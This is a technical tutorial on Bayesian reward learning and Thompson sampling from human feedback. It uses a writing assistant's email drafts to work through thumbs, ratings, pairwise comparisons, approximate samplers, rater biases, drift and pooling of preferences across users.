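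For the Gaussian update, we code a thumbs-up as +2 and a thumbs-down as −2, and set σ² to 4. This coding matches the logistic model at even odds. The precision becomes 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 and *h* becomes 2/4 = 0.5, which gives a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.8. After either update, the assistant would show B instead of A 38% of the time.

The two updates diverge when the labels are one-sided. The table gives the estimated log odds for A, with standard deviations in brackets.

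| Labels for draft A | Gaussian update | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up | 0.40 (0.89) | 0.40 (0.90) |
| 20 up, 0 down | 1.67 (0.41) | 2.13 (0.59) |

The Gaussian update adds 0.25 to the precision for every label, even the twentieth thumbs-up in a row. Its estimate also cannot exceed 2, the code for a thumbs-up, which as log odds corresponds to 88% approval. Two drafts with approval rates of 95% and 99% differ by 1.65 in log odds, but their coded scores average 1.80 and 1.96. With σ² = 4, the assistant would need about 1,200 labels per draft before fewer than one in forty posterior draws favoured the worse draft. Using the actual variance of these labels would reduce that to about 140.

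A model that is linear in the approval rate also makes errors because it gives each feature the same weight at every approval rate. Under the logistic model, a feature that raises approval from 50% to 73% raises it from 95% to only 98%, and no single weight can fit both changes.

The Laplace approximation can't be updated with running sums, because a new label changes the factors for the old ones. If the user now gives draft D a thumbs-down, the most probable weights become (0.18, −0.36). A's predicted approval falls from 60% to 55%, so the factor for its old label changes from 0.240 to 0.248. The program has to keep every label and refit after each new one, although a few steps from the previous peak are usually enough. A method that needs less computation treats the last Gaussian as the prior and fits only the new labels. Chapelle and Li's advertising learner did this after every hour and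 stored only the diagonal of the precision matrix.

### Regret with binary labels

A steeper logistic curve makes good actions easier to tell from bad ones, but most earlier regret bounds get worse as the curve gets steeper. Suppose actions and weights have length at most 1, and a steepness parameter β multiplies their inner product inside the logistic function. These bounds divide by the smallest slope of the curve, which is nearly flat at its ends, so they contain a factor of $e^\beta$, which is about 22,000 when β is 10.

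Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, avoid this factor by bounding the information ratio, the squared expected regret of a round divided by the information gained. They prove that it is at most 9*d*/(2α²) for every β. The constant α measures how well the actions cover the possible weights. To compute it, take the largest inner product any action has with θ, then the smallest such value over all possible θ. The resulting bound on Bayesian regret is

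$$\frac{3d}{\alpha}\sqrt{T\log\sqrt{3+\frac{6\beta T}{d}}}.$$

With ten features, 10,000 rounds and α = 1, raising β from 1 to 10 increases the bound only from about 6,260 to 7,040. However, the theorem assumes draws from the exact posterior, which the Laplace approximation does not provide. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the four drafts if some users dislike both brevity and warmth, because every draft then has a negative inner product with those users' weights, which makes α negative.

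### Ratings on a five-point scale

Treating a rating from 1 to 5 as a Gaussian score works reasonably well if most ratings fall in the middle. But it assumes that the step from 4 to 5 means as much as the step from 3 to 4, and that the average rating can exceed 5.

An ordinal model drops both assumptions. It places four cut-points *c*₁ < *c*₂ < *c*₃ < *c*₄ on the scale of θᵀφ and sets

$$P(\text{rating}\le k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_k-\theta^\top\phi)}} .$$

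Suppose the cut-points are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A draft with θᵀφ = 0 gets a 3 about 46% of the time and a 5 about 5% of the time, and its average rating is 3.0. Drafts with values of 2, 4 and 6 have average ratings of 3.95, 4.68 and 4.94. Each increase of 2 in the underlying reward therefore raises the average rating by less than the one before, by about 0.95, then 0.73, then 0.27, and a Gaussian learner would greatly undervalue the last improvement.

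The Laplace approximation also works here. The factor multiplying φφᵀ is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) at the cut-points on either side of the rating, where *p* is the probability of a rating at or below that cut-point. The top and bottom ratings have only one neighbouring cut-point each. A 3 for the draft at zero contributes 0.39, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down contributes at most 0.25. The designer can fit the cut-points on pilot ratings, but should then leave out the constant feature, because changing its weight has the same effect as shifting all four cut-points by the same amount.

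### Choosing between two drafts

If the user sees drafts *a* and *b* and picks one, the standard model is Bradley–Terry, in which the probability of picking *a* depends on the difference between the rewards:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^\top(\phi_a-\phi_b)}} .$$

This is the logistic model again, with the difference *x* = φₐ − φ_b as the feature vector, so the ±2 coding works for comparisons as it does for thumbs. The coding is accurate when the two drafts are closely matched and inaccurate when one of them nearly always wins.

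Suppose the user prefers A to B, so *x* = (1, −1). Starting from N(0, I), the most probable weights become (0.34, −0.34), which give A a 66% chance of winning the next comparison. The variance of θ₁ − θ₂ falls from 2 to 1.38, but the variance of θ₁ + θ₂ stays at 2 because the choice does not show whether the user likes both drafts or neither. Comparisons between A and C, for which *x* = (0.4, −0.6), would provide information about θ₁ + θ₂.

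The assistant cannot learn the overall level of the reward from comparisons alone. The weight on a constant feature sets that level, but the feature has the same value for both drafts, so it cancels from every difference. The assistant can therefore rank the drafts but cannot tell whether the best one is good enough to show. To judge that, it also needs some thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes or ratings, whose likelihoods can enter the same posterior.

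### Picking the pair

Showing the same draft twice gives *x* = 0 and no information, so the learner needs a rule for choosing two different drafts. Wu and Liu's *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) draws from its posterior twice, but it keeps a win count for every pair of options instead of learning weights on features. If A has beaten B in seven of ten comparisons, the probability that A wins has a Beta(8, 4) posterior, and B comes out ahead in 11% of draws.

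The pseudo-code in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) shows the two phases:

1. Use confidence bounds to discard options unlikely to be the winner. Draw a win probability for every pair, and take the remaining option that beats the most others.
2. Draw new win probabilities for every option against that first choice, and use them to pick its opponent.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) reports that the expected regret with K options is of order K² log T if no pair is exactly even. The method can handle cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which are impossible under any reward function. But it must learn a separate win rate for each pair, which means 4,950 win rates for a hundred options. For the writing assistant, every email also brings new drafts with no record of wins.

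A linear learner can instead draw two sets of weights. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) do this for whole sequences of actions in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, their learner draws two models of the environment and its rewards, follows the best policy under each, and asks the user which of the two trajectories they prefer. A trajectory's features count its visits to each state-action pair. The learner codes the answer as +½ or −½, runs the Gaussian update on the difference between the two feature vectors, and widens the covariance when it draws weights.

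For the writing assistant, this means sampling θ twice and showing the best draft under each sample. After the two scores in the running example, a single draw picks A 86% of the time, B 7% and D 7%, so two independent draws pick the same draft in about 75% of rounds. The assistant could redraw the second θ until the drafts differ, but every round would then include a draft it estimates to be worse.

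Novoseller and colleagues count regret for both trajectories. With S states and A actions per state, they prove that Bayesian regret over T steps grows asymptotically at a rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}.$$

The usual proofs for linear bandits fail here because they assume that the learner gets information from each choice about the same features that caused the regret. With comparisons, both trajectories can be poor while their difference is tiny, so comparing them gives little information about those features. The proof therefore uses the information ratio. It first shows that both policies converge to the best one. It then bounds the regret of one policy against an opponent drawn from a fixed distribution, and finally lets that distribution converge. The result gives no guarantee for any particular finite number of steps, because the learner must also learn how the environment behaves.

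The guarantee assumes that the probability of preferring a trajectory is a linear function of the reward difference. However, the linear version also did well with logistic choices when Novoseller and colleagues tested it on three simulated control problems, with 100 runs each. It clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to a learner that saw the numerical rewards. Versions with Gaussian processes often did best, although no regret proof covers them. These results are encouraging for the Gaussian update on comparisons, but the experiments involved no people.

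Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, compare a trajectory from the newly sampled policy with one from an older policy, so each round needs only one new draw. For much more general models, they state a regret bound of order √T that also contains a power of a constant κ, which must be at least the reciprocal of the preference curve's smallest slope. They set κ to 2 for the logistic curve, but that curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so κ must be at least 4. If total rewards can differ by 10, κ is about 22,000, the same exponential factor that made the older bounds for binary labels so weak.

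### Samplers for large models

With a few hundred features, refitting a Laplace approximation takes little compute. For a neural network with millions of weights, even storing the precision matrix is impractical, and the posterior may have many peaks. The following methods produce approximate posterior draws without that matrix.

Langevin dynamics is a noisy version of gradient ascent. Each step moves the weights uphill on the log posterior and adds random noise *z* from N(0, I):

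$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla\log p(\theta\mid r_1,\dots,r_t)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;z .$$

With a small step size η and enough steps, θ behaves like a draw from the posterior. After A's first score in the running example, the brevity weight has precision 5 and variance 0.2. The walk produces a variance of 0.27 with η = 0.1 and 0.205 with η = 0.01. A new score adds one term to the gradient, which for a Gaussian score is (*r* − θᵀφ)φ/σ², and the walk continues from where it was. The step size has to shrink as scores accumulate, because the walk diverges once the precision exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1, this happens at the fifth score for A, when the precision reaches 21. Smaller steps avoid this, but the walk then explores the poorly known directions slowly, so successive draws resemble each other.

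An ensemble replaces the posterior with M models. Each model starts from weights drawn from the prior and has its own random noise added to every score. It is then trained to minimise squared error plus a penalty for distance from its starting weights. When A scores 0.8, a model with a starting brevity weight of −0.5 and noise of +0.3 computes a new weight of (−0.5 + 4 × 1.1)/5 = 0.78. Another, with a starting weight of 0.9 and noise of −0.4, computes (0.9 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 0.50. For a linear model and a fixed set of scored drafts, each result is an exact draw from the posterior. Without the added noise and the penalties centred on different starting weights, all the models would converge to the same ridge estimate.

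In each round, the learner picks one of its M models at random and shows the action that is best under that model. With only M models, the learner can miss a good action. After two scores in the running example, B is best in 7% of draws, so there is a 48% chance that it is best in none of ten models. The learner would then not show B until new scores made it best in one of them.

Epistemic neural networks, which Osband, Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023, represent the variation with a single network that takes a random vector *z* along with the features. Each value of *z* gives a different reward function. The linear sampler μ + Sz is a simple case. To choose a draft, the learner draws one *z* and evaluates every draft with it, which preserves the correlations between their rewards. The learner adds each new score to the training data and updates the network with gradient steps on the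 prediction error for several values of *z*, each with its own noise added to the score. This takes less computation than training many separate networks, but the quality of the draws depends on how well the network learned to use *z*.

### Filtering in a subspace

Kalman filtering updates a Gaussian one observation at a time, like the covariance form of the exact update. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) apply it to reward networks by letting the weights vary in only 200 directions. To find these directions, they train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons, record its weights along the way, and extract the main directions in which the weights moved. The posterior is then a Gaussian over 200 coordinates rather than over the network's more than 4,000 weights.

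When a comparison arrives, the filter computes the predicted probability *p* and its gradient *g* with respect to the 200 coordinates. With *y* equal to 1 if the user picked the first option and 0 otherwise, a version with a single output updates the mean *m* as

$$m'=m+\frac{\Sigma g}{v+g^\top\Sigma g}\,(y-p),$$

where *v* is an assumed noise variance. It then reduces the covariance as in the exact update and can discard the comparison. Zhou and Biyik also add a little variance before each update so that the filter stays responsive.

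In the tests, a program with access to the true rewards labelled 60 comparisons in each of twelve simulated control datasets. The filter took about 12 minutes per run, compared with 355 for a Laplace approximation and 780 for Markov chain sampling of the last layer, because both of those methods refit to all the data after every label. The filter predicted held-out choices significantly better than ensembles and the Laplace approximation, but not significantly better than the last-layer sampler.

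The learner in these tests chose comparisons by expected information gain, so the results do not directly measure Thompson sampling. This rule did not significantly outperform choosing comparisons at random with the same filter (*p* = 0.077). The tests support the speed advantage well, but they give little evidence that the filter's uncertainty improves exploration. Zhou and Biyik also found the method sensitive to all its noise settings.

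A constant *v* can make the update too small when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1 and the label contradicts it. Suppose the filter gives one option a probability *p* = 0.99 of winning, with a variance of 1 in the log odds, and the user picks the other. The gradient contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0099. With *v* = 0.07, the value Zhou and Biyik use, the update lowers the log odds from 4.60 to 4.46, while the Laplace approximation lowers them to 3.62. Setting *v* to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of such a label, gives almost the same answer as Laplace.

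### An exact posterior on the last layer

Most reward networks end in a linear layer, which takes a weighted sum of the features computed by the earlier layers. If the designer freezes those earlier layers and treats the features as φ, the exact Gaussian update applies to the last layer's weights, and each new score updates Λ and *h* as usual. For thumbs or comparisons, the Laplace approximation can approximate the posterior over the same weights. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, the last-layer sampler was slow because it needed 520 steps of a Markov chain after every label, which Gaussian scores would make unnecessary.

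This posterior omits uncertainty about the features. If the frozen layers compute the same features for a warm reply and a sarcastic one, scores for warm replies will make the assistant equally confident about sarcastic ones.

Retraining the network changes what the features mean. Suppose retraining leaves the predictions the same but swaps the two features, so that warmth is now first and brevity second. The stored mean of (0.567, −0.486) then predicts −0.486 for draft A and 0.567 for draft B, the reverse of what the user's scores supported. Real changes are less tidy, but they also make the stored Λ and *h* useless, and the posterior stays narrow despite the error. The program has to run every logged draft through the new network and recompute Λ and *h*. With *n* scores, that takes *n* passes through the network and on the order of *nd*² operations, so it is practical only if retraining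 is occasional.

### When a small error costs reward forever

A sampler can stay close to the true posterior in every round and still have regret that grows in proportion to T. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved this for separate actions. They measured the error with α-divergences, a family of distances between distributions. Two members are the Kullback–Leibler divergences

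$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\int p\log\frac pq,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\int q\log\frac qp,$$

where P is the true posterior and Q the approximation. The first is large if Q leaves out weights that P considers plausible. The second is large if Q includes weights that P considers nearly impossible.

Suppose a sampler uses the true posterior 90% of the time and otherwise draws weights under which B is best. Its density is always at least 0.9 times that of the true posterior, so KL(P, Q) is at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. But once there is enough data to establish that A is better, the sampler still shows B in 10% of rounds. With a gap of 0.4 between the drafts, it loses 400 points over 10,000 rounds. More data doesn't help, because the 10% error rate doesn't depend on the data.

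The opposite error is to explore too little. After two scores in the running example, A beats B with probability 0.89. A sampler that draws only weights under which A wins never shows B, and its KL(Q, P) is log(1/0.89), or about 0.12. If the scores for A don't change the 11% probability that B is better, the divergence stays at 0.12, and if B is in fact better, the sampler loses reward in every round. Phan and colleagues prove a precise version of this result for two actions when the worse action's rewards carry no information about the gap between the two.

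Phan and colleagues constructed these samplers to fail, and they stress that low regret is still possible with a constant error. They also simulated a milder error on a problem with two actions, worth 0.6 and 0.5, and a prior that favoured the worse one. Over 100 rounds, multiplying the standard deviations of the draws by 4.5 or by 0.3 gave higher regret than exact sampling.

Forced exploration fixes the second kind of failure. In round *t*, the learner picks an action at random with a probability that shrinks towards zero but sums to infinity over time, such as 1/*t*. This makes only about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds. Every action is still tried infinitely often, so the true posterior concentrates on the best one. An approximation with bounded KL(Q, P) must then concentrate there too, and the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution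 to the posterior, usually minimises this divergence. For a large enough ensemble on separate actions, the divergence is bounded with high probability. Forced exploration does not help a sampler that keeps choosing a bad action despite a correct posterior.

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) extended the analysis to linear rewards with changing lists of actions in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*. They showed that widened Thompson sampling keeps its worst-case rate of $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, with larger constants, if two α-divergences stay bounded, and that bounding only one is not enough. In the examples above, KL(Q, P) grows without bound for the sampler that always includes B as the posterior rules B out, and KL(P, Q) is infinite for the sampler that never includes B.

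## Scores from human raters

The update assumes each score equals the draft's true value plus independent noise with the same known variance. Suppose the writing assistant now serves a shared inbox, and several colleagues score its drafts. Some are harsher than others, some are careless, and they disagree about what makes a good reply. Their standards can change over months or depend on the drafts they have just read, and they leave many drafts unscored.

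Simulations often leave these complications out. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, produced ratings from 1 to 10 by adding truncated Gaussian noise to a known reward, and warn that real feedback may contain various biases. The Gaussian update can be extended to handle most of these complications, usually by adding a few weights, but not a bias that all the raters share.

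### Raters of unequal reliability

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), volunteers taught simulated robots by rating short video clips as good or bad. Seven volunteers taught a robot to run, and one of their robots ended with a reward below −10. All the other training runs in the study's two scored tasks ended above zero, usually above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the task, though a single bad result could also be due to chance in training.

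If rater *j* has noise variance σⱼ², the update for that rater's scores uses σⱼ² in place of σ². Suppose the second score in the running example, −0.2 for draft D, comes from a careless colleague with variance 1 instead of 0.25. That score counts a quarter as much, so the warmth weight moves to −0.27 instead of −0.49. Its standard deviation is 0.79 instead of 0.58, and the chance of showing B instead of A rises from 11% to 18%.

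The assistant can also learn the variances. Given a set of weights, the posterior for σⱼ² is inverse-gamma. Its shape is *a* + *n*ⱼ/2, where *n*ⱼ is the number of scores from rater *j*, and its scale is *b* plus half the sum of that rater's squared residuals. A program can alternate between drawing the weights and drawing the variances. With the earlier prior, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5, each rater's expected variance starts at 0.25. Ten scores that each differ from the predicted score by one point raise it to 5.5/7 ≈ 0.79.

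*Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) reviews regret theory for noise that varies between rounds. Some of the algorithms need to observe the noise variance after each round. Two early methods for unknown variances were computationally inefficient, a problem that a more recent one solves.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, simulated eight trainers who labelled moves in a small Pac-Man game as right or wrong, with accuracies from 20% to 90%. A learner that estimated each trainer's accuracy performed better than one that assumed 80% for everybody. In runs with a single trainer, assuming the wrong fixed accuracy severely hurt performance. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the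 time, because the learner could reverse the labels. A model with a separate σ² for each rater cannot reverse scores, so it would treat a colleague who misread the slider and scores everything backwards as merely noisy.

Yamagata and colleagues' learner also had the game's points as evidence of which moves were good. The writing assistant can check a rater's scores only against its own predictions, which are based mostly on the other raters' scores, so a rater who is right when everyone else is wrong will look unreliable.

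One variance per person may also be too coarse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, notes that an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. With enough scores, the designer can give each colleague one variance for legal emails and another for all other emails.

### Harsh and generous raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how differently people use a rating scale. The data came from PRISM, a public collection in which people scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Raj took the predictions of one reward model and fitted straight lines from them to the scores of 1,394 raters. On held-out scores, the typical errors were:

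| Calibration | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One line for everybody | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| Separate lines, pulled towards the average line | 23.3 |

The last row is an improvement of 8.6% over a single line. Correcting only the raters' offsets, meaning how generous or harsh each one was overall, gave 7.5%, and correcting only their slopes gave 0.7%. The offset gain persisted when Raj shuffled the model's predictions, as expected, because a rater's overall harshness doesn't depend on the draft. Demographic data could not replace individual scores, because only gender, of six characteristics, had a reliable link to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

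To include offsets in the linear model, give each rater *j* one extra unknown, *b*ⱼ:

$$r=\theta^\top\phi+b_j+\varepsilon .$$

The model is still linear, so the program only has to add one entry per rater to the feature vector, with 1 for the rater who gave the score and 0 for the others. If Ana scores draft A and Ben scores draft D, the feature vectors become (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0, 1). The usual update applies. When choosing a draft, the assistant ignores the offsets because they would add the same amount to every draft's score.

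Suppose each offset has prior mean 0 and variance 0.25. After the two scores in the running example, the estimated weights are (0.45, −0.33) instead of (0.57, −0.49). The assistant attributes part of the good score to Ana's generosity (an offset of +0.17) and part of the bad score to Ben's severity (an offset of −0.10).

Psychologists and exam boards have long used the same idea for ordered ratings, in the many-facet Rasch model. In the version that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) use in *Rating the Raters*, the log odds of one rating category against the one below it equal the comment's score minus the question's difficulty, the rater's severity, and a threshold for the category. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply item response theory, the family of models that includes this one, to human labels of AI output.

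### Why offsets need overlap or a prior

Suppose the true weights are (0.4, 0.8), so B is the better draft. Ana scores only A and is half a point too generous, while Ben scores only B and is half a point too harsh. Their scores average 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, so an assistant that doesn't model rater offsets becomes increasingly certain that A is better.

Adding offsets does not fix this by itself. The scores determine only the sums θ₁ + *b*₁ = 0.9 and θ₂ + *b*₂ = 0.3, and any split between weight and offset fits them equally well. The prior therefore determines the split, which is proportional to the prior variances. With a variance of 1 for the weights and 0.25 for the offsets, four fifths of each sum goes to the weight, which gives (0.72, 0.24). The standard deviation of each weight stays at 0.45 however many scores arrive. The assistant still prefers A, but it chooses B 22% of the time,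 and those trials are wasted if Ben rates every B.

Having both colleagues score both drafts resolves the problem. Ana's averages are then 0.9 for A and 1.3 for B, and Ben's are −0.1 and 0.3. Both put B ahead by 0.4, and Ana scores each draft one point higher than Ben does. The weights and offsets are still ambiguous, because adding a constant to both weights and subtracting it from both offsets leaves these averages unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice between A and B, but it matters if the assistant can decide to show nothing. A prior centred on zero resolves it, which amounts to assuming that the raters are fair on average.

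Raters don't all have to score the same drafts. If Ana and Ben share some drafts, and Ben and a third colleague share others, all three are on one scale. The corpus that Sachdeva and Boudol use has 50,070 comments and 11,143 human raters. Its original scale relied on 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each. With a linear model, raters need fewer drafts in common, because the same weights apply to every draft. The simplest safeguard for the writing assistant is to assign emails to colleagues at random.

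Comparisons between two drafts cancel any offset, just as they cancel a constant feature, but they take longer to collect. Participants in the study by White and colleagues gave about 14 ratings a minute but fewer than 9 comparisons.

Some raters also stretch or compress the scale. If rater *j* multiplies every value by a slope *a*ⱼ, the assistant can replace the score with (*r* − *b*ⱼ)/*a*ⱼ and the noise variance with σⱼ²/*a*ⱼ². A colleague who uses only half the slider has a slope of 0.5, so the assistant removes the offset and doubles their scores. This quadruples the noise variance, so each score counts a quarter as much. When the slope is unknown, it multiplies other unknowns and the posterior is no longer Gaussian, but a program can alternate between drawing slopes and drawing weights. Correcting for slopes alone helped little in Raj's data, so offsets are the better place to start.

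### Standards that drift

There is less evidence about how raters change over time. Raj also fitted the lines to the earliest 80% of the ratings and tested them on the rest. The improvement was 7.6%, with an uncertainty interval that included the 8.6% found with a random split. This suggests that rating habits were fairly stable within that dataset, but the dataset can't show how one person's habits change over a year of using an assistant every day. White and colleagues list attention span and fatigue among their open problems but did not measure either. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, allow for such effects with a smooth curve that describes how sharply raters distinguish good from bad over a session.

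The first standard repair is a Kalman filter. It assumes that the weights take a small random step between rounds, with covariance Q, called the process noise. The assistant adds this to its covariance and then updates as usual:

$$\Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma+Q,\qquad\text{then update }\mu\text{ and }\Sigma\text{ with the new score.}$$

Suppose the only feature always equals 1, with σ² = 0.25 and Q = 0.000025. The weight then drifts by about 0.05 over 100 rounds. The posterior standard deviation settles near 0.05 instead of shrinking to zero, and each new score moves the estimate by about 1% of the prediction error.

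The second repair discounts old data by a factor γ slightly below 1:

$$\Lambda\leftarrow\gamma\Lambda+\frac{\phi\phi^\top}{\sigma^2},\qquad h\leftarrow\gamma h+\frac{r\,\phi}{\sigma^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the latest score has weight 1, the one before it 0.99, the next 0.98 and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the posterior is about as narrow as one based on just the last 100 scores. A score loses half its weight after 69 further scores and 99% of it after about 460.

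Suppose the assistant has 1,000 scores for draft A, and the user's brevity weight then changes from 0.4 to −0.4. The estimate falls to zero after another 1,000 scores for A without discounting, or after 69 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

When nothing has changed, discounting discards useful data. After 10,000 scores for a single feature, the standard deviation would be 0.005 without discounting, but with γ = 0.99 it stays at 0.05. For a choice between A and B, the effective 100 scores are split between the two drafts. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.1 at best, when the assistant shows both equally often. If B is 0.1 points better and the assistant's estimates are exactly right, at least 16% of draws still rank A higher. This loses about 160 points over 10,000 emails, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of emails.

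The draws are also wider than necessary in this case. If tastes are constant, a weighted average with γ = 0.99 is as accurate as a plain average of 199 scores, but the posterior is as wide as if it were based on 100, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times too large.

The two methods differ most for weights that recent scores do not inform. Discounting doubles their variance every 69 rounds. If 460 emails pass without any score for a warm draft, the variance of the warmth weight rises from 0.335 to about 34, and most draws for it fall outside the slider's range. The Kalman filter would add only about 0.01. A designer who prefers discounting can prevent the explosion by discounting the scores and leaving the prior alone:

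$$\Lambda\leftarrow\gamma\Lambda+(1-\gamma)\Sigma_0^{-1}+\frac{\phi\phi^\top}{\sigma^2},\qquad h\leftarrow\gamma h+(1-\gamma)\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0+\frac{r\,\phi}{\sigma^2}.$$

Weights without new scores then drift back to the prior.

The Kalman filter is also more flexible than discounting. If moods change faster than tastes, its process noise can be larger for the offsets than for the taste weights. The noise can also grow with the number of days since the last score, so the posterior is wider when a user returns from a month's holiday. Discounting has only one number to choose, which is probably why it is common in simple systems. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), which uses Thompson sampling to choose what a public robot says, includes a discount on past successes and failures but reports results with the factor set to 1 (no forgetting). Yamagata and colleagues used a factor of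 0.98 when tracking how reliable each trainer was.

### Scores that depend on recent drafts

A fairly good draft can look excellent after a poor one. Mignemi and colleagues model this by letting the quality of the previous item affect how severely a rater scores the current one, with a separate effect for each rater.

In the linear model, suppose the user subtracts a fraction ρ of the previous draft's value. The expected score is then

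$$\theta^\top\phi_t-\rho\,\theta^\top\phi_{t-1}=\theta^\top(\phi_t-\rho\,\phi_{t-1}),$$

so the assistant can run the ordinary update with φₜ − ρφₜ₋₁ as the feature vector. If ρ is unknown, it can add the previous draft's features as *d* extra entries with their own weights. It ignores those weights when choosing, because they affect all of today's drafts equally.

With true weights (0.4, 0.8) and ρ = 0.5, draft A scores 0.4 on average after a worthless draft, while draft C scores 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32 on average after draft B. A has the higher recorded score, although C's true value is 0.32 points higher.

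Raters can also compare a draft with the assistant's usual behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe work by MacGlashan and colleagues on trainers who praise an improvement generously, then stop once it becomes routine. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than what the agent normally does. For the writing assistant, this would mean subtracting the average features of recent drafts from φ. A user who has come to expect draft B gives it scores near zero, and without that correction the assistant estimates that B is worth nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues showed with synthetic feedback that whether such algorithms converge depends critically on whether people give feedback in the way the algorithm assumes.

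### Drafts that nobody scores

The assistant can ignore skipped drafts if a colleague skips them at random, just as it can ignore delays that do not depend on the scores. But people rarely skip at random. Loftin and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that some trainers mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mainly punish mistakes, and some hardly respond at all. Experience of training pets was one of the factors that affected which strategy a trainer used.

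Silence therefore means mild disapproval from one person and approval from another. Recording every skip as a zero is wrong for both. The assistant can instead give skips a likelihood of their own, for example

$$P(\text{rater }j\text{ responds})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_j+c_j\,\theta^\top\phi)}} .$$

The parameter *u*ⱼ describes how often the rater responds overall. A rater with positive *c*ⱼ tends to respond when pleased, and one with negative *c*ⱼ tends to respond to complain. If *c*ⱼ is zero, silence is uninformative. Because the likelihood is logistic, the update needs an approximation, such as Laplace's.

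Instructing the raters may be an easier remedy. According to Zhang and colleagues, Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that the agent would treat their silence as positive feedback and others that it would treat silence as negative. These instructions changed what the trainers meant by silence, and the agent performed well only when it interpreted silence the same way. The designer of the writing assistant could tell users that an unscored draft counts as acceptable.

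### Whose reward to learn

Raj points out that correcting a rater's offset and positive slope never changes which of two drafts that rater prefers. So if Ana likes warm replies and Ben doesn't, no such calibration will reconcile them. Such disagreement is probably common. The reward model in Raj's study learned from the pooled preferences of 1,113 people and correctly predicted the choices of 278 others in 64% of pairs. Some of the errors come from careless choices or a weak model, but a single reward function also can't match people who want opposite things.

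The simplest option is to keep one θ for everyone and treat disagreement as noise. The assistant then learns the reward of an average rater, with each person weighted by the number of scores they give. Suppose Ana's warmth weight is 1 and Ben's is −0.6. Their mean is 0.2, but if Ana gives nine of every ten scores, the estimate approaches 0.84.

Reliability weights distort the average in the same way. If both raters give the same number of scores, but Ana's noise variance is 0.25 and Ben's is 1, the estimate approaches 0.68. Weighting by reliability is right when all raters are estimating the same quantity, but when they want different things, it gives more influence to those whose scores are more consistent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that ignoring differences between people can bias the estimated reward and produce behaviour that suits the intended population poorly.

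Fitting a separate model to each person's scores lets us learn that person's own reward without assuming anything about how people resemble each other. This suits an assistant that writes drafts for the same person who scores them. The drawback is that the model for each new user starts from the vague prior.

Partial pooling lies in between. It gives each person the weights θ̄ + δⱼ, where θ̄ is the population average and δⱼ is a personal deviation with prior N(0, T). The expected score is

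$$(\bar\theta+\delta_j)^\top\phi=\bar\theta^\top\phi+\delta_j^\top\phi,$$

so the ordinary update again works on a longer weight vector, with one block for θ̄ and one for each person. A rater's offset is the special case in which only the weight of a constant feature differs between people. To choose a draft for Ana, the assistant draws all the weights together and adds her deviation to θ̄.

For a single weight, the estimate is a weighted average of what the person's own scores suggest and the population mean. The person's own scores get the weight

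$$\omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V},$$

where τ² is the variance of the weight between people and V is the noise variance of the personal estimate. Raj used this formula to pull the individual lines towards the average line.

Suppose warmth weights in the population have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, and the assistant has learned both numbers from earlier users. A new user scores only draft B, with σ² = 0.25. The separate model starts from the prior N(0, 1). The table gives the typical error in the estimate of that user's warmth weight.

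| Scores from the new user | Average rater | Separate model | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Averaged over users, partial pooling does at least as well as the alternatives throughout, but it can do worse for an individual. For someone whose true weight is −0.5, the expected estimate after one score is 0 with partial pooling and −0.4 with a separate model. In Raj's data, pulling the lines towards the average helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%. The pull is strongest for people with few scores, so if a minority group also scores less often, the assistant will treat its members as more typical than they are. Raj recommends checking such raters separately when unusual views matter.

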